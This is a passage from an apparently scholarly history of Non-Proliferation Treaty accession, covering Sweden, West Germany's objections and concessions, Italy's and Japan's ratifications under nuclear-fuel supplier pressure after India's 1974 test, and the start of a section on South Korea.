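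Informal American protection is another possible explanation. A 1960 National Security Council document said that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be prepared to help as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter has found no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government this. But the two countries' officers were in close contact, Sweden was buying and building American missiles, and much of its military planning after 1960 assumed American help. Cole (1994), in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, calls the idea that NATO's nuclear umbrella somehow covered Sweden "a most astonishing logic". Edilson (2008), in *Undéns tredje väg*, reports Cole's claim that around 1950 Sweden secretly asked for an American promise to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, and did not get one.

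This belief in American help probably explains why the officers gave up so easily. In 1954 Swedlund had said that Sweden needed nuclear weapons, but by 1965 his successor, Rapp, was calling the question political and asking only for research money. The belief also made it easier for the Conservatives to drop the idea of a Swedish bomb. It explains much less about Erlander, who turned against the bomb because he thought it would make Sweden more vulnerable. It can hardly explain the change in public opinion, since the government was still telling voters that Sweden would defend itself alone.

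## West Germany, an ally under American nuclear protection

Sweden could only guess whether the United States would help it in a war, but West Germany had a written promise as a member of NATO, backed by American troops and nuclear warheads on its soil. It still held out longer than most of Europe, so nuclear protection alone does not seem to have been enough to make it accept the NPT. In October 1969, the British foreign secretary could name only six European states that had not signed: Albania, France, West Germany, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland (Hansard, 1969). West Germany signed on 28 November 1969 and ratified on 2 May 1975.

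West Germany's signature mattered more to the treaty's sponsors than almost any other, and the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had signed. American officials worried less about what Bonn was doing than about what its growing nuclear industry would one day let it do. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, this made the country a prime target for non-proliferation diplomacy.

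### The promise of 1954

In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The Western allies required this before letting the country rearm and join NATO. Schrafstetter (2024), in *The Long Shadow of the Past*, points out that Bonn could still acquire nuclear weapons from someone else or help to build them abroad.

Adenauer's government wanted to keep its nuclear options open. It could use a potential German bomb as something to bargain with if Moscow ever agreed to discuss reunification, and the British and French weapons programmes made West Germany look like a lesser ally. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States was open to nuclear attack, and many Germans doubted that it would still risk a nuclear war for Europe.

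*Bonn und die Bombe* (Küntzel 2014), a German history that draws on interviews with dozens of diplomats and officials, reports that in 1958 the defence ministers of West Germany, France and Italy secretly agreed to produce nuclear weapons together. Adenauer knew of the agreement and told his cabinet that he wanted German weapons "as quickly as possible" through European cooperation. The three countries never carried out the plan, and the German public learned of it only in 1989, from the memoirs of Franz Josef Strauß, who had been the German defence minister.

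West Germany also moved closer to nuclear weapons through the United States. In March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, agreed to equip the army with missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. German soldiers would operate the missiles, and Americans would keep custody of the warheads. By June 1965 so many American weapons were in the country that the American ambassador, George McGhee, told Chancellor Ludwig Erhard that Germany was "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, 'Nuclear Matters'* (1965).

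American intelligence found no West German nuclear weapons programme, and an estimate of June 1963 reported "no indications" of plans for one. President Kennedy had already told the British defence minister in September 1962 that if West Germany began one, the United States would have to reconsider its guarantee to keep forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". American protection therefore depended on West Germany not building a bomb years before the treaty existed.

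### The shared NATO fleet

Washington hoped to satisfy the Germans with a share in an allied nuclear force. The Multilateral Force (MLF), which Eisenhower's administration proposed and Kennedy's took up again, was to be a fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. It would have given Bonn a limited say over nuclear weapons without giving it any of its own. According to the Wilson Center, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the fleet was partly meant to keep the Germans from demanding their own arsenal.

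Moscow did not believe this. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued that contact with the weapons would infect West Germany with "the nuclear disease", and the Soviet Union refused to sign any non-proliferation agreement while the plan was still under consideration. Britain also disliked the plan, and France opposed it. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's administration agreed to let the plan lapse gradually. Its end cleared the way for the American-Soviet breakthrough on the NPT in the autumn of 1966. Schrafstetter counts that breakthrough among the causes of the fall of Erhard's government, since Erhard had staked his prestige on the fleet.

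Many Germans felt that Washington had reversed its policy. Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, complained that the Multilateral Force (MLF) had aimed at long-term equality, while the treaty aimed at inequality.

During the talks on the 1963 test ban, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Kennedy a way to make that inequality easier to accept. If the Germans signed a general agreement alongside many other states, he wrote, they would not lose face, and a later nationalist leader could not attack the limits on German arms as "another Versailles", meaning the 1919 peace treaty that disarmed Germany. But German politicians and journalists were soon comparing the test ban to Versailles, and they did the same with the NPT.

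### The attack on a discriminatory treaty

In late 1966 Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, formed a coalition with the Social Democrats, whose leader, Willy Brandt, became foreign minister. The cabinet split over the treaty almost at once. A State Department intelligence paper, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), listed the objections at the height of the quarrel.

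Strauß, by then finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, called the treaty a "super Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the Allies discussed Germany's future without Germans present. In a letter to Kiesinger he vowed to "fight against" it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Other opponents called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension" and worse than the Morgenthau plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Grewe told an American colleague that the treaty would "institutionalize inequality" among the main European countries.

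Several objections were more practical. Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, a Bavarian deputy, feared that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. Fritz Berg, president of the industry federation, feared that German firms would miss the civilian benefits of weapons research. Gerhard Schröder, the defence minister, wanted to keep the right to nuclear-armed missile defences. Strauß and perhaps seventy Christian Democratic deputies objected that the treaty would rule out a West European nuclear force.

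Hughes thought that the economic complaints, though specific, did not "reach to the heart" of the opposition. The deeper grievance was that West Germany would be permanently inferior to Britain and France, and that Washington had made a deal with Moscow behind its back. When told that they would be giving up nothing they had not given up in 1954, opponents replied that accepting limits in an agreement with the Soviet Union was quite different from accepting them in an agreement with allies. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin 1967), a background paper for the American party at Adenauer's funeral that April, traced the German problems to Bonn's unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently unless the Soviet Union became less hostile to reunification.

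Hardly anyone in this debate was asking for a German bomb. Schröder told American officials in February 1969 that there was "no issue whatsoever of any German national nuclear authority". Küntzel, however, concludes that West Germany never really gave up the nuclear option, and that it developed parts of its civilian programme to keep open a role in a West European weapons programme or, failing that, a national weapons programme. The hedging Küntzel describes is compatible with Schröder's statement. The critics were defending a future possibility and their country's rank, which required no plan to build a weapon.

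Kiesinger wavered. In April 1967 Hughes (1967), in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, suggested that Bonn might have decided to kill the treaty if it could avoid the blame. But even Grewe conceded that West Germany could hardly hold out alone against the treaty without appearing to want its own nuclear weapons. The Nazi past made that suspicion especially damaging. Herbert Wehner, the Social Democrat who supported the treaty most firmly, reportedly said that the country could shed its image as a troublemaker only by making many concessions in advance, including signing the treaty.

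### What Bonn obtained before it signed

West Germany did not belong to the United Nations or to the disarmament committee in Geneva, where Mexico and Sweden had to argue for their amendments, but it could go straight to Washington. Küntzel judges that no other non-nuclear government had as much influence on the treaty's wording. Malin reports that most of the changes to the draft between December 1966 and April 1967 came "in direct response to German requests".

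One change barred inspections from hampering a member's economic or technological development, and another moved the right to peaceful nuclear energy from the preamble to the body of the treaty. Bonn also helped soften the clause on Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already inspected nuclear material in its member states. Under an earlier draft, the IAEA would have applied its own safeguards if the two agencies had not reached an agreement within three years. On 19 April 1967 the West Germans proposed wording without this automatic takeover, and the Americans accepted it the next day. Kiesinger reportedly also wanted a time limit of perhaps fifteen years. The April draft had no time limit, but the final treaty postponed the decision on its duration for 25 years.

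Other gains came as American interpretations of the text. They started from the principle that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits, so that whatever it does not mention remains lawful. Four conclusions followed:

- The United States could supply its allies with missiles and aircraft, as long as it did not hand over the warheads.
- NATO members could consult each other and plan together for nuclear war.
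- American warheads could stay on allied territory under American control. Once the allies decided to go to war, the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
- A future European federation could inherit British or French nuclear weapons if it controlled its members' defence and the related foreign policy. A looser grouping could not receive any.

The interpretations therefore protected the existing German-American arrangements, including the missiles that German soldiers operated, but not the MLF or anything like it. Critics worried that Moscow would later reject these interpretations. In July 1968 Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Bonn's disarmament commissioner, confirmed that the vague wording of Articles I and II, which each side could read in its own way, reflected "a quite conscious dissent" between the superpowers.

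West Germany also gained a larger part in planning for nuclear war. NATO had set up a Nuclear Planning Group after the MLF failed, and in October 1968 the group asked the British and German defence ministers to draft guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. In a paper of May 1969, they proposed that three governments should take part in any decision to fire: the owner of the warhead, the owner of the missile or aircraft, and the country from which it would be launched. NATO adopted guidelines based on this work in December 1969. The American president kept the final decision and had to consult the allies only if time and circumstances allowed. Helmut Schmidt, the new defence minister, nevertheless said the Europeans had a very extensive say, which could include saying no.

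Another demand concerned the Soviet Union's claim to a right to intervene in West Germany, which Moscow based on Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, the special provisions on the enemy states of the Second World War. Kiesinger complained in a television interview in January 1969 that the Soviets wanted to treat the Germans as pariahs and at the same time demanded their signature (reproduced in a Foreign Office telegram, Duckwitz (1969), *Staatssekretär Duckwitz an die Botschaft in Washington*). When West Germany signed, the American secretary of state, William Rogers, declared that the two articles gave nobody a right to intervene there by force unilaterally. He added that any armed attack on West Germany would bring an immediate allied response (U.S. State Department, *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures*, 1969).

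Bonn put its own terms in writing on the same day, and IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reprints them. The government understood that NATO "or an equivalent security system" would continue to ensure its security, that the treaty would not hamper European unification, and that signing did not mean recognising East Germany. In the longest part, on the nuclear industry, the government stated that nobody could deny West Germany materials or equipment merely by alleging that it might use them for weapons, and it quoted an American assurance that the treaty would not make any country technologically dependent. The government expected disarmament talks to begin without delay but did not make disarmament a condition.

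### Brandt, Moscow and the election of 1969

Brandt had wanted to sign more than a year earlier. In July 1968 he wrote to Kiesinger that Bonn should sign by early autumn and that the "credibility of our détente policy", the attempt to relax tensions with the Soviet bloc, depended on it. Brandt believed Moscow would not listen to West Germany unless it signed, because a West Germany that kept its nuclear options open could not persuade its eastern neighbours that its aims were peaceful.

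In August Soviet-led forces crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, which made Brandt's argument much harder to make. In February 1969 Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, wrote to his colleagues that he could not support a policy that gave away anything essential without progress towards a European peace settlement. By April Brandt had accepted a delay until after the September election. According to the *New York Times*, which Küntzel quotes, one aim of the delay was to deprive Strauß of a campaign issue.

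The election brought the Social Democrats and the small Free Democratic Party to power, with Brandt as chancellor, and West Germany signed two months later. Brandt obtained few new terms in the meantime. The outgoing cabinet had already settled its interpretation of the treaty and, in August, had agreed on a list of points still to be clarified. Küntzel finds that the new government adopted that interpretation unchanged. A delegation went to Washington at the end of October, mainly to make sure the Americans would not disown the interpretation. Since the terms were much the same under both governments, the concessions probably do more to explain why a majority could accept the treaty than why West Germany signed when it did.

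Brandt's eastern policy helps explain when West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His government timed its approaches to Moscow about a mutual renunciation of force to match its steps towards joining. West Germany signed first, then concluded the Moscow Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1970 and entered the United Nations in 1973. Opponents had objected that Bonn would give up its nuclear option and get nothing from the Soviet Union, but Brandt was willing to sign before he knew what he would get in return.

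### How much the umbrella explains

American protection made a German bomb less necessary. It also made one more dangerous, because building it might have led the United States to withdraw that protection. This helps explain why so few politicians asked for a national weapon, and why Bonn's terms for joining the treaty began with NATO. Brandt's government even said that NATO's dissolution would be grounds for leaving the treaty.

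But West Germany had the same protection when Strauß denounced the treaty in 1967 and when Brandt signed it in 1969, so the protection cannot explain the change in position. It may even have made resistance easier. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany never signed. Grewe replied that the alliance would face "a severe stress test" if Germany brought the treaty down, but that Germany could get through it. Schnippenkötter expected little more than annoyance among American Democrats. Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the consequences of refusing it, and a third official assessed them differently. Still, O'Mahoney notes that when President Nixon told his government in early 1969 not to press allies to join, he had West Germany particularly in mind.

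In Verdier's terms, refusing the treaty carried a smaller penalty than building a bomb. Washington might have abandoned a nuclear-armed West Germany, but it was unlikely to abandon one that only declined to sign. American protection therefore better explains why West Germany did not build a bomb than why it joined the treaty.

### Inspections and the delay until 1975

West Germany took five years to ratify the treaty after signing it, mainly because of inspections, and the delay had little to do with protection. In its note of November 1969 it had announced that it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. It did not want a second set of inspectors in plants that Euratom already checked, particularly when France, a Euratom member with its own nuclear weapons, would not have to accept them under the treaty. West Germany wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings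 without repeating its work, and wanted inspectors to measure the flow of nuclear material at a few strategic points without access to the rest of a plant. In September 1968 it had invited delegates from 41 states to its Karlsruhe research centre to see how this could work.

By early 1969 the nuclear industry was pressing the government to sign. France would not allow talks between Euratom and the IAEA to begin until West Germany signed, and once the treaty was in force, American exports of nuclear material to Euratom countries would depend on the outcome of those talks. A joint uranium enrichment project with Britain and the Netherlands also required West Germany to join the treaty. In January 1969 the trade journal *atomwirtschaft* warned that further delay would harm German competitiveness more than signing would. Supply worries thus influenced the German decision, but they arose from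 the treaty's own export rule, years before any supplier threatened to cut off states that stayed out.

Euratom, its seven non-nuclear member states and the IAEA signed an agreement on 5 April 1973 that largely followed the principle of verification. The government sent the NPT to parliament that September. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1973), it justified joining by the political expectations that other states had of West Germany, though the country had complained about those expectations for years.

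On 20 February 1974 the Bundestag approved ratification by 355 votes to 90, and the inspection agreement unanimously. India tested its nuclear device three months later. O'Mahoney cites historians who credit American encouragement after that test with the ratifications of 1975, including West Germany's. In West Germany, that encouragement could have affected only the final step, since parliament had already decided. Bonn deposited its ratification on the same day as four other Euratom members, so the date probably depended on the slowest of the five, and American pressure on the others may have brought it forward. In its declaration that day, Bonn again began with disarmament and NATO, and added that inspections must not put its nuclear industry at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

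## Japan and Italy, which feared losing nuclear fuel

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 came too late to change much in West Germany, but the Italian and Japanese parliaments had not yet approved the NPT. Both countries were allies under American nuclear protection. Italy had signed the treaty in January 1969 and Japan in February 1970, but each took more than six years to ratify it. They ratified only after the United States and Canada had let them know that states outside the treaty might lose access to nuclear fuel.

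### Why Italy held back

Since the 1950s Italian governments had hoped to share in nuclear weapons through NATO or a European force, mainly to keep level with the other large European powers. Italy's Supreme Defence Council repeatedly ruled out a purely national bomb, according to Nuti's *Italy as a Hedging State* (in Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy*, 2017). In late 1966 the United States circulated a draft treaty that barred the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, and most Italian politicians and diplomats saw it as a betrayal. The Italian government then proposed so many changes to the Americans that Nuti wonders whether it hoped to stop the treaty altogether. Italy was still not ready to sign in 1968, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, a collection of declassified records).

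After signing, Italy expanded its nuclear industry in ways that would also have been useful for weapons. It took a share, eventually 25 percent, in Eurodif, a French-led project to enrich uranium, and in 1970 it opened a pilot plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. The navy began work on a missile that could reportedly carry a one-ton warhead 1,600 kilometres. Nuti has found no sign that Italy decided to build a bomb, although some of the relevant archives are still closed. He describes its conduct as hedging, or trying to keep as many technical options as possible without breaking the treaty.

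Until April 1973, Italy, like West Germany, also had a formal reason to delay, because it was waiting for the inspection agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.

### Nixon's hint to Sato

President Nixon did not mind if the allies delayed. At a January 1969 discussion of the treaty, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, asked how hard the United States should push other countries after its own ratification, and Nixon replied that he wanted no arm-twisting. Kissinger (1969) then ordered officials, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, to sound optimistic that others would sign or ratify but not to pressure them.

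Nixon went further with Japan. On 7 January 1972 he hosted Prime Minister Eisaku Sato at his house in San Clemente, California. The announcement of Nixon's coming trip to Peking had shocked Japan. The State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972), drafted by an American interpreter, records that Sato asked whether Japan should move quickly to ratify the treaty. Nixon answered that each country should decide for itself and that the United States was not pressing Japan. He added that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and then asked Sato to forget the remark.

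Sato asked his ambassador, Nobuhiko Ushiba, whether inspection was the only thing holding up ratification, and Ushiba said it was. Nixon returned to his argument that Japan's position would be stronger if its possible opponents had cause to worry, and said Japan would do better not to say exactly what it would not do. Sato replied that the war was still a deep shock to the Japanese and that all of them abhorred nuclear weapons. He described a visit to the museum in Hiroshima the year before.

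O'Mahoney concludes that Nixon wanted China to think Japan might build a bomb. In June 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that he had avoided endorsing the treaty in Tokyo, although the State Department wanted him to, and had privately told Sato that the San Clemente line was still American policy. In February 1973 he advised Sato to ignore anyone who said otherwise.

Because Ushiba named inspection as the only obstacle, Nixon probably approved a delay that was already under way. Nixon's remark did more damage later, when it became known in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. In September 1974 Masahiro Nishibori, a Japanese disarmament diplomat, told American officials that the party's few opponents of the treaty relied largely on the claim that Washington did not want Japan to ratify. American protection gave Washington influence over Japan, but for two years the White House used that influence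 to encourage delay.

### How India's test helped the treaty's opponents

India called its explosion peaceful, and it had not violated the treaty because it had never joined. But the test suggested that the treaty could not stop new states from building nuclear devices, and officials in Rome and Tokyo who disliked the treaty immediately drew that conclusion.

In Rome, resistance centred on two senior foreign ministry officials, Roberto Ducci, the director for political affairs, and Roberto Gaja, the secretary general. In June 1974 Gaja published articles under a pen name arguing that the treaty had failed to stop proliferation and gave states without nuclear weapons no adequate guarantees. He wanted a new legal category, "non-military nuclear states", for states that could make weapons quickly but chose not to. On 3 July the defence staff also wrote to the defence minister that the Indian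 test had made the treaty meaningless, and recommended postponing ratification until after the review conference planned for spring 1975 (Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note from CSMD to MD on Italian ratification of the NPT* (1974)).

The same note contains some evidence for regional reciprocity. When Italy signed in 1969, its foreign and defence ministries had agreed to delay ratification, partly to see what the more important countries of Europe and the Mediterranean would do. The note listed Algeria, Israel, Portugal and Spain among those that had not signed, and Egypt, Libya and Turkey as signatories with strong doubts. Although its neighbours' absence was a good argument for waiting, Italy ratified ten months after the note, while Algeria, Egypt, Portugal and Turkey were still not parties.

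In September 1974 the magazine *Politica e strategia*, which had dubious links to the far right, published essays on the cost of a national bomb, and its director called for Italian tactical nuclear weapons. The press attacked the idea for weeks, and 142 leading physicists wrote to the foreign ministry asking for immediate ratification. The Indian test had therefore also given the treaty's Italian supporters a public cause, but only after some of its opponents had gone too far.

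Japanese Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly in June 1974 that his government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify the treaty under the conditions of the time. Yoshiro Kawashima, director of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center, told the Americans that right-wing members of the ruling party now commonly advocated keeping the nuclear option. He said no Japanese politician or official would have done so openly two months earlier.

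The United States made the problem worse that same month by announcing plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. U. Alexis Johnson, a former ambassador to Tokyo, had heard that Japanese supporters of ratification mainly argued that Japan might otherwise lose the United States as a fuel supplier. The planned sales undercut that argument, and Kinji Moriyama, the head of the Science and Technology Agency, and other opponents quickly cited them as proof that Japan could keep its fuel without ratifying.

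### Washington and Ottawa change course

Five days after the test, Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. He was unenthusiastic, and wanted to act together with other powers rather than have the United States go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014). In early August he approved a plan to bring the main nuclear exporters together, starting with Moscow and Paris (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *The Secretary's Analytical Staff Meeting on Non-Proliferation*, 1974). The plan led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate what they sell and on what terms.

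Kissinger was more sceptical about pressing states to ratify. At a staff meeting that August he asked why the treaty mattered and whether anything the United States did could make others join. Winston Lord, his head of policy planning, replied that the treaty already existed, limited exports and prohibited "peaceful" explosions. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed concentrating on Italy and Japan because both were close to a decision, and a warning that nuclear deliveries or cooperation might depend on membership could be enough to persuade them to ratify.

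Iklé's remark also makes it harder to claim that the pressure caused the ratifications. After the test, American officials still thought Japan, Italy and West Germany reasonably likely to join within a year, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*. The pressure may only have sped up ratifications they already expected. But the Japanese and Italian governments became more doubtful about ratifying after May 1974, and Nishibori said in early 1975 that if Japan did not ratify then, it never would. The pressure seems to have mattered most in keeping the two governments, which had meant to ratify, from changing their minds.

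Canada reacted more strongly because India had made the plutonium for its device in a Canadian-supplied reactor. Ottawa reviewed all its nuclear exports and announced much stricter rules in December 1974, after which it refused new nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified the treaty. That month the cabinet applied this condition to a reactor sale to South Korea. O'Mahoney suggests that Washington was less blunt because it had many more dealings with the same allies, and a quarrel over fuel could have damaged other interests.

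### Italy looks for a way round

Ducci planned to keep Italy's fuel supply without the treaty. In February 1974, before the Indian test, an inter-ministerial meeting in Rome had decided to handle the Euratom inspection agreement separately from the NPT. Ducci explained the reasoning to an American diplomat a few weeks later. American fuel came to Italy under an agreement between the United States and Euratom, so he thought ratifying the inspection agreement alone would protect deliveries. Italy could then wait for the results of the 1975 review conference. After the test, he told a West German colleague that he had seen no sign that delaying ratification would affect American deliveries.

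The American embassy in Rome advised Washington to avoid anything that would let the Italians go on feeling sure of nuclear supplies while they stayed outside the treaty. American officials therefore hinted that supplies could depend on joining, but never quite stated this as a condition. When Ducci argued in February 1975 that Italy would face fewer inspections outside the treaty, Iklé answered that non-members might increasingly find themselves at a disadvantage.

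The Americans could also use credit to put pressure on Italy. The oil embargo of October 1973 had made nuclear power urgent for Italy, which was considering twenty new plants by 1985. In late 1974 Arnaldo Angelini, the president of the state electricity company Enel, asked American officials, including President Gerald Ford, to help finance a large expansion that included four of these plants. The State Department advised Kissinger to reply that prompt ratification would help remove legal and political obstacles. In January 1975 Iklé told an Italian diplomat, Eric Da Rin, that without ratification Congress might intervene and cooperation on credits and nuclear energy could suffer. Da Rin complained that everyone was putting pressure on Italy, although neither superpower had raised an outcry when India tested its nuclear device.

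Several governments pressed Italy to ratify the NPT. West German diplomats warned that an Italian refusal would harm both the European Community and West Germany, and a Soviet diplomat said that his government talked to the Italians about the treaty "all the time". Australia's prime minister, Gough Whitlam, visited Rome in late January 1975 but did not agree to supply uranium, because his government had not yet settled its export policy. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, came in March and said that Canada would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy had ratified both the NPT and the inspection agreement.

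By then Italy had failed to find a legal way to get inspections without joining the NPT. Under Article 25(b), the inspection agreement stays in force only while the states concerned are parties to the treaty, so if Italy stayed out, it would lack the inspections that its other agreements, including those on fuel, required. Italy asked for a waiver of this clause. The other governments understood why and refused, telling Italy that the agreement would not take effect until every affected state, including Italy, had joined the treaty.

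Moro's cabinet agreed on 19 February 1975 to send the treaty to parliament, which approved it on 23 April. Italy deposited its ratification on 2 May. Nuti thinks that the disappointing talks with Whitlam and Trudeau may have removed the government's last doubts. Trudeau's visit can explain at most part of Italy's decision, since the cabinet had acted several weeks before he arrived. In February the American embassy still feared that the Italians would add reservations or slow the bill, and Trudeau's refusal may have stopped them from doing so.

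Prime Minister Aldo Moro gave his reasons in a letter of 7 May to the Italian ambassador in Tokyo, who had begged him not to put his name to such an unequal treaty. The last of several reasons was that Italy needed uranium for power stations, and the Western countries that sold it had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification. The foreign minister, Mariano Rumor, also linked the decision directly to a long-term supply of fuel. Gaja, who had opposed the treaty throughout, became ambassador to Washington, and at his first meeting there in July wanted confirmation that the Americans would not cut off enriched uranium.

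Other factors also influenced Italy. An internal CIA assessment of April 1975 mentioned the failed legal manoeuvre, the shortage of oil and Italy's wish to take full part in the review conference that opened on 5 May, which only members could do. Italy was also promised a nearly permanent seat on the IAEA's board of governors, which Ducci said "more or less compensated" it for accepting non-nuclear status. The seat might support the status explanation, but the offer persuaded neither Ducci nor Gaja. According to the American ambassador, the pressure worked by making their political superiors, who had given the treaty little attention, aware of what Italy would lose by delaying further.

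### Japan and the suppliers

Washington first had to convince the Japanese that it wanted them to ratify. Nishibori had advised that even a low-key remark from Ford to Tanaka would be decisive. Kissinger included such a remark in his notes for Ford's visit to Tokyo in November 1974, and advised Ford against heavy pressure. But in February 1975 the American embassy in Tokyo reported a growing feeling that the United States no longer cared, and American officials complained that the trade minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, was misrepresenting Kissinger's earlier remarks. On 24 February the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, formally told the Japanese ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible. Tanaka's successor, Takeo Miki, then promised Ford that he would proceed.

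Ingersoll added that ratification would give Japan more weight in its dealings with supplier countries. In September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of nuclear materials and equipment. Outsiders could not tell how much lay behind these hints. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs, writing to its embassy in Tokyo, wondered whether the Americans had set Japan conditions that Canberra did not know about.

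American and allied export policy probably persuaded the Japanese more than these conversations did. After members of Congress criticised the sales to Egypt and Israel, the administration required both countries to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, terms at least as strict as those for treaty members. Israel backed away from the sale, perhaps to keep inspectors out of its Dimona reactor, and the opponents of ratification in Tokyo lost their best example. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in London in November 1975. By early 1976 Japanese industrialists were convinced that their future supplies depended on ratification, and an official at the trade ministry said they were alarmed at how strict the rules for non-members had become.

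In early 1976 Iklé told visiting members of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, that Congress would support nuclear trade much more readily with treaty members. A Japanese government representative made the same argument to the lower house's foreign affairs committee, saying that suppliers had grown steadily stricter towards non-members since the Indian test and that Japanese nuclear power would suffer if Japan stayed outside the treaty. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

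### Keeping supplies or gaining them

Fuel was thus central to both decisions, but this does not clearly support the peaceful-use bargain. Italy and Japan had already built large nuclear industries with foreign help while outside the treaty, and their governments worried mainly about losing that help.

| What was at stake | Main source | Did the state already have it? | Link to ratification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
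| Enriched fuel for Italy | United States | Yes | Hinted |
| Uranium under a new contract for Italy | Canada | No | Stated outright |
| Loans for Italian power stations | United States | No | Hinted |
| Nuclear materials and equipment for Japan | United States | Yes | Hinted |

Italy's case is mixed, since it wanted new loans and a new uranium contract as well as its existing deliveries. But before May 1974 it could reasonably have expected the new loans and contract without ratifying. The suppliers mainly withdrew from non-members what they had previously been willing to sell to everyone, rather than adding a benefit for members. Japanese officials asked whether members might get something extra, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants that no non-member had received. The United States gave general assurances that membership would put Japan in a better position.

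Verdier's formula adds the reward *a* and the penalty *d*, so they have the same effect on whether a state joins. But the great powers must keep providing a reward for as long as members expect it, while a threat requires very little of them if the other state gives in.

American protection does not explain the timing either. Italy and Japan had it throughout the years of delay, and none of the approaches to them that O'Mahoney describes involved a threat to withdraw it.

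### Did members receive more nuclear help?

If suppliers favoured NPT members, those members should have received more nuclear help. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that suppliers mostly used nuclear help strategically, to strengthen their allies, court the enemies of their enemies and support fellow democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little, and NPT membership, if anything, made a state less likely to sign an agreement with a supplier.

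O'Mahoney replies that the suppliers never carried out their threats against Italy and Japan because both states ratified to avoid the consequences. For example, a supplier might warn ten states that it will stop deliveries unless they join the treaty. The eight that depend on its fuel join and keep receiving it, while the other two stay out and buy fuel elsewhere. A researcher who later compares members with non-members will find that both groups have fuel and may conclude that membership made no difference, although the warning changed eight decisions. This is a selection effect, because the states most likely to suffer from staying out are also the most likely to join.

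Fuhrmann's unit of measurement adds to the problem because he counted new agreements, whereas Italy was partly worried about deliveries under an existing one. Italy could have lost that fuel, or kept it by ratifying, without signing any more or fewer agreements. Fuhrmann's data also begin 24 years before the Indian test, so they include a long period in which suppliers rarely asked buyers to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty.

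Dane Swango objects on historical grounds that the negotiators never treated nuclear assistance as something given in exchange for renouncing weapons. He also concluded from the diplomatic records that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies to force states to join. O'Mahoney presents his cases as evidence against this, but the two accounts mostly concern different years. Nixon's 1969 order fits Swango's description of American policy, and the hints to Italy and Japan began only in 1974. The governments may well have made no such bargain in 1968, and suppliers may well have imposed something like one six years later.

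Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, agrees with O'Mahoney. Using case studies of states' decisions, she argues that after the Indian test most major suppliers made their help conditional on non-proliferation agreements, and that this was an effective way to persuade states to join the NPT. She describes nuclear assistance as an offer, so her account is closer to the idea of a peaceful-use bargain than O'Mahoney's is. O'Mahoney's description fits Italy and Japan better, since their governments spoke mainly about keeping their supplies.

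The ratifications by Japan, Italy and South Korea show that threats can work on states that depend heavily on one or two suppliers, but not how often suppliers would have carried out those threats. The selection effect therefore does not support every claim about supplier pressure. In June 1975, eight weeks after ratifying the treaty itself, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, although Brazil had not signed. According to the National Security Archive, France, which was also outside the treaty, helped limit the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines to what the least strict exporter would accept. A state with something to offer such a seller had much less reason to fear being cut off than Italy and Japan, which still relied on the United States for fuel while Eurodif had yet to produce any.

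## South Korea, from a secret weapons programme to continued membership

South Korea signed the NPT on 1 July 1968 but did not ratify it for nearly seven years. It ratified nine days before Italy, under the same kind of pressure from nuclear suppliers. Unlike Italy, it had a secret weapons programme, which continued for about twenty months after ratification. North Korea has since announced its withdrawal from the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and many South Koreans say their country needs its own, but South Korea remains a member.

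### A weapons programme as American troops left

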